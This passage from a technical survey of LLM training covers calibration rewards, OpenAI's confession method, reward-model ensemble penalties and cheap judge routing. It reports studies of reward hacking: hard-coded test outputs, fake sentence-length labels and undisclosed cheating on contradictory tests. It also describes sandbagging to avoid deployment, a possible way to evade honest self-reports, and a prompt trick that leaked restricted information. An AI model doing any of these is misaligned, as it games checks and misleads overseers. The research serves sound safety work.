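Calibration improved on all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. Plain supervised training on the decision, without reasoning, gave an even lower ECE of 0.053 to 0.069, but was less accurate. The targets probably explain some of the remaining overconfidence. With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the average target for the chosen option is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and with a 50% chance it is still 0.75.

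Fan and colleagues apply a similar idea to open-ended answers. They reserve two tokens that stand for high and low confidence and use their relative probability as c. This makes c a continuous output of the network, so a squared-error loss can adjust it directly, even if the policy never samples a better number. They keep DCPO's separate advantages for the answer and for a written analysis of confidence. They report that their method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared on mathematics and code.

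### A separate model for confidence

The surest way to keep calibration training from changing the answers is to train a separate network to estimate confidence. Ni and colleagues train the policy with ordinary GRPO and save its internal activations and whether each answer was right. They then train a small four-layer network to predict correctness from the activations, using squared error as the loss. The policy never receives a calibration reward, so it keeps GRPO's accuracy of 63.8%. In this experiment, the small network's confidence had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 on mathematics, better than either RLCR or DCPO.

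Earlier attempts at a separate confidence model were less successful. Ma and colleagues trained a small network on a finished GRPO model and got an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of only 0.575. They conclude that calibration after training is insufficient. But their network received only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which could contain much less information than the activations. When Ni and colleagues trained their own network on fresh responses from the finished policy, its ECE was 0.120. Using responses saved throughout training worked slightly better and avoided 14 hours of extra sampling.

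Transfer to new subjects is less certain. Lee and Lee's external confidence model matched RL-ARC's AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, but scored 0.57 on other kinds of question, compared with 0.69 for RL-ARC. Wu and colleagues' extra PPO network also did worse than stated confidence on SimpleQA. Ni and colleagues found the reverse on factual questions, where their network, trained with targets that included group accuracy, had an ECE of 0.104, far lower than RLCR or DCPO.

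A network trained on the GRPO policy's activations was also tested on policies trained with DCPO, at three stages of their training. At every stage, it gave better confidences than the policies wrote. The DCPO policies' activations therefore contained information about correctness that their written confidences did not reflect. A separate network can use that information, but this requires access to the activations and does not improve the confidence that the model writes for its users.

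## A second output rewarded only for honesty

A stated confidence covers only whether an answer is right, so it doesn't show whether the policy ignored an instruction or used a trick to pass a test. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, which they call a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method.

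After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report with three parts. The first lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. The second assesses whether the answer met each one, and the third lists any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model, the judge, scores only how complete and accurate the report is. That score is the report's reward and does not affect the answer's reward.

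According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers included confessions in training 25% of the time and trained on ordinary tasks the rest of the time. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether an answer broke a rule, so developers can add confessions to almost any training task.

### What an admission costs

Suppose a policy has to write a function and passes the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. It receives a reward of 1 from the tests. If the policy admits the shortcut, the judge accepts the admission 95% of the time. If the policy denies the shortcut, the judge detects it 30% of the time.

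One developer subtracts 0.8 from a single total whenever the judge concludes that the policy cut a corner. Another leaves the answer's reward alone and gives the report a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it as honest. The average rewards are:

| Report | One total with a penalty | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the shortcut | 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24 | 1 for the answer, 0.95 for the report |
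| Denies the shortcut | 1 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.76 | 1 for the answer, 0.70 for the report |

When the answer and the report share one total reward, admitting the shortcut lowers that total by 0.52 on average. With separate rewards, admitting it leaves the answer's reward unchanged and raises the report's reward by 0.25. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare separate rewards to a tip line where the policy can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

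Replacing the penalty with an honesty reward, but still adding all the rewards together, could train a model to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a real attempt succeeds 10% of the time, for an average task reward of 0.1, and its report earns only 0.8 because it's hard to tell whether the attempt worked. A useless answer earns 0, but a report admitting that it's useless earns 1. The totals are 0.9 and 1.0, so training would favour giving up, which is the same problem as confidence reward hacking. If the report's reward isn't used to train the answer, the comparison is only between 0.1 and 0, and training favours the real attempt.

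*hacktrace* (2026) reports a related failure in coding experiments that used a self-report score as a penalty. In some of the longer runs, the policy stopped writing solutions, perhaps because the penalty on honest code had become larger than the reward for passing the tests. This did not happen in runs whose self-report detector had more complete labels, so errors in the score probably contributed.

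### Why honesty might be the easiest path

Barak and colleagues argue that when the answer and the report are rewarded separately, even a weak judge can lead a policy to cheat in the answer and be honest in the report. In their example, a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating earns more reward. Separating the rewards doesn't by itself make the report honest, because the judge of the report may be just as easy to fool. But a policy that cheated can show exactly how it did so, and checking one specific claim is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. If an honest report convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more than lying.

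Let q be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission and f the probability that it accepts a false denial. The argument holds whenever q is greater than f, even if the judge is imperfect. In the table above, q is 0.95 and f is 0.70.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar comparison, though not with confessions. In one of their tasks, a model decided whether a program had a bug. Calling a buggy program correct always earned b. Calling it buggy earned r only if the model gave an input that made the program fail, which it managed with probability p before training. Comparing average rewards predicts that the model will stay honest if pr exceeds b. They tested this prediction on two code models, on logic problems and on a mathematics task with a reward for abstaining. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they defined as being honest 20%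 of the time or less.

Two of their other results could matter for confessions. In runs just above the threshold, honesty fell before it recovered, and in the code experiments it fell nearly to zero, so a developer who stopped early could draw the wrong conclusion. When pr was three times b, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A reward that favours admissions too strongly might likewise teach a policy to confess to things it hasn't done.

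### When leaving a fault out pays

A commenter on the forum copy of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues gave an example in which q is less than f. A policy has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing this on its own, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a true explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The policy gets the full reward 99.9% of the time if it mentions only a few small faults, but 95% of the time if it admits the tampering.

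One of the researchers replied that they are giving the judge more computing time and heavily penalising omissions. In this example, the penalty would have to be enormous. If an omission scores −L when the judge catches it, honesty earns more only if

0.95 > 0.999 − 0.001L,

so L must be above 49. The commenter proposed a bonus for the most serious fault that the policy truthfully admits. This could be much smaller, because a bonus of just over 5% of the ordinary reward would be enough to make 0.95 × (1 + bonus) larger than 0.999. But it would also reward the policy for inventing serious faults, unless the judge could reliably reject them.

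Other commenters raised an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows instead of what a person checking its work would believe. A policy that correctly predicts the judge's conclusion and repeats it scores well even when the judge is wrong. The researchers reply that a policy can't predict the judge perfectly, so telling the truth and giving evidence is safer. This is convincing for a hard-coded output, which the judge can check in the code, but much less so when the judge could neither find the fault nor confirm it after reading an admission.

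### Results with GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI tested the trained model on evaluations that were unlike its training tasks and meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as on how honest it was. The model would have hidden or missed one fault in ten if it misbehaved in 44% of its responses, but half of its faults if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

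The average also conceals some variation. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model confessed to at least half of its faults in 11 of 12 evaluations. The article also gives combined results for five evaluations of hallucination, where the fault is making something up:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
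| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to 95.3%, so any rates calculated from them are approximate. The model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations, and it confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. About 78% of the answers that came with a confession contained a hallucination. A developer could use confessions to decide which answers to check, but couldn't treat each one as proof of a hallucination.

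It's less clear how much of this came from the training. ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as much more likely to confess, but GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without the training. Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. The reports changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often listed the behaviour as a failure to meet a specific objective, and less often said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

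This may be an improvement in thoroughness more than in honesty. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed faults to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The researchers found no deliberate omissions in the reports of either the trained or the untrained model. A stronger test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its reports and measure whether confession training stops it.

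Reports got worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. But the behaviour is worrying because of its motive, and a reader who saw only the admission might mistake it for ordinary error. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it.

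The model's chain of thought, its reasoning before it answers, can reveal more about its motives than a confession does. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitoring model did better with the confession, the chain of thought or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some. Many of the tests measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, which a confession isn't designed to report. But confessions still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought.

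### A test with a flawed main reward

In the most direct test of the easiest-path argument, the researchers used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. During training, the policy learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence regardless of the sentence's real length, and the judge caught fewer violations.

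The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and eventually the policy admitted nearly 100% of its violations. Its reports were also mostly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it wasn't simply confessing every time. A weak judge can therefore reward cheating in one output and honesty in the other, as the argument implies.

This was a favourable case, however, because a judge that misses a short sentence in a long letter can probably still confirm the error once the report points to that sentence and counts its words. The experiment also had no comparison run with the flawed reward but without confession training. The reports might have become more accurate even without that training, for example if a policy that often uses a trick also gets better at recognising it.

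### Known faults and unknown ones

A model can confess only to faults it recognises, but it may also fail to disclose faults it does recognise. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass every test. Models from the GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families cheated in 65% to 86% of their attempts. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. The models were writing ordinary work reports, not confessions, and the gap between these two rates suggests that a reward for disclosure could have a large effect.

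Asking for a separate report may not be enough. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model with no special training filled in a structured self-report while writing its answer, and the report mirrored the answer. This was a case study of one scenario, and the self-report differs from a confession, which a model writes after its answer.

Some evidence suggests that training models to admit one kind of fault makes them more likely to admit others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and found that they became more likely to reveal hidden goals from their system prompts, even when the prompts told them to keep those goals secret.

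Barak and colleagues point out that when the same network writes both the answer and the confession, the confession can draw on the model's internal activations, including reasoning that it never put into words. But because the weights are shared, confession training could change the answers, just as training on confidence tokens can. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using an adapter to produce the honest report. The adapter is a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model answers, so training it can't change those answers.

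A model trained to be honest with a judge may not be honest when no judge is present, as the o3 promise test described earlier suggests. One of the confession researchers hopes that enough training will make honest reporting a reflex, but suggests that a capable model could get around this reflex by adding misleading material to its own context before it writes the report. The researcher says there is no known defence against this yet.

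Confessions could create a security problem too. Another commenter reported getting more than 20 models to leak restricted information by imitating a system prompt and asking them to list what they were hiding. The researchers replied that a deployed model would need to accept confession requests only from the real system message. They also said confessions need more study before deployment.

Even an honest confession does not discourage the fault, because the answer keeps its reward. If a developer deducts reward for admitted faults, the model once again loses reward by admitting them, as in the single-total column of the first table. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could make the confessions less effective for this reason.

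A developer can instead use confessions to find and fix the tasks that reward cheating. This changes future rewards without penalising the response that revealed the problem. Sometimes the fix is simple. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the agents that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts.

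## Penalties for the reward model's own uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for responses that the reward model can't score reliably. Calibration rewards and confessions instead concern the policy's assessment of its own answers.

### Getting a mean and a variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. When all ten scored one short answer about who created Superman, the scores varied widely. A group like this is called an ensemble. Its members often differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of some weights and the order of the training data. If K members give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, then

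μ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K and σ² = Σ(rᵢ − μ)²/(K − 1).

The mean μ is the ensemble's estimate of the reward, and the variance σ² measures how much its members disagree. Some papers divide by K instead of K − 1 when computing σ².

A single reward model can also estimate both a reward and its uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to predict a series of quantiles. They use the median as the score and the width of an interval around it as the uncertainty. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate a confidence interval for each reward and choose the sampled answer with the highest lower bound.

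Ensembles and quantile intervals capture different kinds of uncertainty. Ensemble members disagree because their data are limited and their training is partly random, and more data would reduce the disagreement. A quantile interval also covers real differences between raters, which more data would not remove. Penalising a wide interval could therefore lower a poem's reward simply because readers' tastes differ.

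The scores also need a common zero point. If one reward model's scores are always ten points higher than another's, the variance between their scores is 50 on every response, even though the two models predict the same preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid the problem by using a reward model that takes two responses and predicts only the difference between their scores.

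### Three rules and a common formula

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward:

mean: μ

minimum: the lowest of r₁ to r_K

mean minus variance: μ − λσ².

The mean offers the least protection, because one model's large overestimate can raise it. The minimum can't exceed the true reward unless every model overestimates it. In the last rule, λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of variance.

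Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that connects all three. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but must pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach. To find it, let Q* be p with each reward's probability multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled. Then for any Q,

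average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log E[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*),

where E is the average under p. The last term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the cautious reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, changes become free, and it gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the formula becomes

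μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the variance is 1.6 and the minimum is −1.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Mean − λ × variance | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1.80 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −14.60 | −0.92 |

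The two columns agree when β is large. At β = 0.25, the variance penalty pushes the reward below all ten of the ensemble's scores, so the result can't be a weighted average of them. The exact formula never goes below the lowest score.

The variance also ignores the direction of the disagreement. If eight models scored the response −1 and two scored it 2, the variance would still be 1.6, and at β = 1 the penalty would still be 0.8. The exact formula deducts 0.97 when the two models in the minority give the lower score and 0.39 when they give the higher one.

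Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few models provide too little data to estimate the shape of the distribution in more detail. They report no experiments, and their formula gives values of λ far from those in use. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The formula gives λ = 50 for that coefficient, but they set λ to 0.1 or 0.5 in their main examples. At λ = 50, a variance of 0.1 would lower the reward by 5 points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's β need not equal the policy's, and suggest that a hand-tuned λ may compensate for variances that don't match the real errors.

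### Why deduct anything?

A developer who only wants the highest expected reward would use the mean and ignore the variance. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of their formula with the signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises the reward. The argument for deducting reward for uncertainty is that training selects responses with high scores, and a response can score high because the reward model overestimates it. Large overestimates are more common where the variance is high.

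Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between three options, where the worst option has the least reliable score. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and optimised a policy on each. Of the policies that ignored the scores' variances, 39% did worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% of those that took the variances into account.

As shown earlier, a fixed penalty that is too small only delays an exploit. Setting λ = 1/(2β) also addresses this weakness, because the penalty grows as β falls and optimization pressure rises. Suppose good responses score 1 with no disagreement between the models, and an exploit has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 0.5. The exploit's penalized score is then 2 − 0.25/β, which is below 1 when β is below 0.25. This works only if the models disagree about the exploit.

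### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the main ensemble had five reward models with 44 million each. All five learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate how often human raters disagree.

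They first used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 sampled responses. All three beat a single reward model, by about 30% in gold score with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually led to over-optimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in PPO training. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. An ensemble of four models did noticeably better than one of three, but five models did little better than four.

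Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different responses more than half the time.

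An ensemble of five could therefore share one pretraining run or combine five different ones. This made a difference when the ensemble's mean score was used to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. With the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy this often:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
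| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate PaLM 2 judge also favoured ensembles but detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

The choice of rule mattered less than the make-up of the ensemble. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation, which Eisenstein and colleagues used in place of the variance, helped slightly with some of the smaller reward models.

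### Errors that every model shares

Policies trained with reinforcement learning against an ensemble still learned to exploit it. Lists appeared in about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data, but in roughly 50% of the trained policy's answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so an uncertainty penalty based on their disagreement would have been small.

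Each model's error on a response can be written as b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is specific to model i. Averaging K models divides the variance of the specific errors by K but leaves b unchanged. The variance between models measures only the specific errors, so it gives no information about b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

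Strong training then shifts the policy towards errors of this kind. Suppose half of a policy's initial responses are good and score 1. Another 1% exploit an error in some of the models, with a mean score of 2 and a penalty of 1.5. A further 0.01% exploit an error in all the models, with a score of 2 and no penalty. The rest are poor and score 0. Without a penalty, the 1% would become as common as the good responses when 1/β reaches about 3.9. With the penalty, they become rarer relative to the good responses, but the shared exploits still become as common as the good responses when 1/β reaches about 8.5, and raising λ doesn't change that figure.

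Low disagreement between the reward models late in training is hard to interpret, because the policy might have stayed among responses that the models score accurately, or it might have moved towards errors they share. When Coste and colleagues trained with noisy labels, the variance between models grew by about 2.5 times under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The gold score also improved in this experiment, which supports the first explanation, but a developer without a gold model couldn't check this.

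Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. More varied members would help. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train each member on a separate part of the preference data. Their members are policies trained with DPO, so the method needs no reward model. For each response, their method takes the lowest probability that any member gives it, after a correction for scale, and rescales the results. They prove that this limits over-optimisation when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite and each response has its own adjustable probability. But splitting the data leaves less for each member, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every reward model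 all the data.

### A penalty based on a few models

Even without shared errors, a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models.

In the earlier example, two of the ten models were sceptical of the response. Suppose a developer could afford only five of the ten, chosen at random:

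| Sceptics among the five | Chance | Mean | Variance | Penalised score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One | 56% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Two | 22% | 0.8 | 2.7 | −0.55 |

All ten models together give a penalised score of 0.60. These errors don't average out during training, because the same five models score every response. A policy can learn to produce the kinds of response that those five happen to agree on.

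The penalty can also lower the scores of good responses that are merely unfamiliar. Suppose a conventional answer has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, while a better, more original answer has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.5. At λ = 0.5, their penalised scores are 0.95 and 0.75, so training favours the conventional answer. The high variance shows that the better answer's score is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

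### Later tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the variance penalty on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The unpenalised baseline was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. A larger model judged how often each policy's response beat a reference response.

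| Task and policy | Before training | No penalty | Variance penalty | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
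| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The variance penalty did worse than no penalty on all four summary tests and better on both AlpacaFarm tests. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made the policies worse, and the penalty kept them close to where they started. These results are consistent with the penalty mainly discouraging change, which helps when the change would be harmful.

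The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the penalty's ensemble had only three reward models, each smaller than the single model in the other runs. However, larger reward models didn't fix the penalty's poor results on the Pythia 1B summaries. Four of the penalty's six results also come from a single training run.

Ono and colleagues' own method uses one reward model and changes the weight of each response's update. For each response, they calculate the distance Δ that the reward model's final layer would have to move to reverse the sign of the advantage. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution. With ε = 0.1, a response with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage, one with Δ = 0.1 has no effect, and one with a smaller Δ is pushed in the opposite direction. They argue against assuming one worst-case reward model for every response, because this gives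 the same correction to reliable and unreliable scores. But their method still needed a KL penalty, because it collapsed with a coefficient of 0.001, just as ordinary training did.

Pan and colleagues also shrink the advantage instead of deducting from the reward. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good response scores 8, and a long, repetitive one gets an unreliable score of 20. The group mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one 1.66. Their method multiplies each advantage by

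signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response),

which brings the bad response's advantage close to zero. But the good response still gets a negative advantage, because the group mean still includes the unreliable 20. A penalty subtracted from the reward would avoid this. If it lowered the 20 to 5, the group mean would fall to 5.25 and the good response would be above it. Pan and colleagues tested only how well their reward model predicts ratings, and left policy training for future work.

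Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the variance, which penalises moves towards uncertain responses more heavily. They state that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)), but this is correct only if the variance is the same for every response. Suppose two responses both score 0, have variances of 1 and 2, and each start with a probability of 50%. At β = 1, their formula leaves both at 50%, but the optimum is 65% for the first and 35% for the second. The method therefore lowers the probability of uncertain responses too, even though it deducts nothing from their scores.

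For each pairing of policy and reward model, they trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. The final rewards varied less with this method. Some of this stability could come from a stronger KL penalty overall. In some experiments, a language model gave each response a range of scores between 1 and 100. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as in the ordinary runs.

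### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer can use the uncertainty to decide which scores to check instead of including it in the reward. Xu and colleagues trained a fast reward model on 6,766 human comparisons. For each pair of responses, the model predicts the difference between them and gives an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from its training data. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead. These differences are enough to calculate each response's advantage.

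They tested this on two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model prefers the better response. For comparison, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
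| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to a judge achieved most of the available accuracy gain and took 609 seconds. Judging every pair took 1,113 seconds, and judging none took 107.

Using the system to train a policy produced smaller gains. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no judge, 28.5% when about 18% of pairs were chosen at random and sent to the judge, and 29.8% when a similar share of uncertain pairs was sent. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, one of the runs with random pairs matched the best result from uncertain pairs.

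Routing uncertain cases to a judge avoids two faults of a penalty. It doesn't mark down an original answer for being unfamiliar, because the judge can still prefer it. It can also flag a strange response that every member of an ensemble would overrate, because the uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. But routing doesn't correct the reward model's errors on familiar kinds of response, which never reach the judge, and a policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

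Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain cases could also go to human annotators, whose answers would become new training data for the reward model. This would reduce the model's uncertainty. A penalty works against this, because it trains the policy to stop producing the responses that would be most useful for training the reward model.
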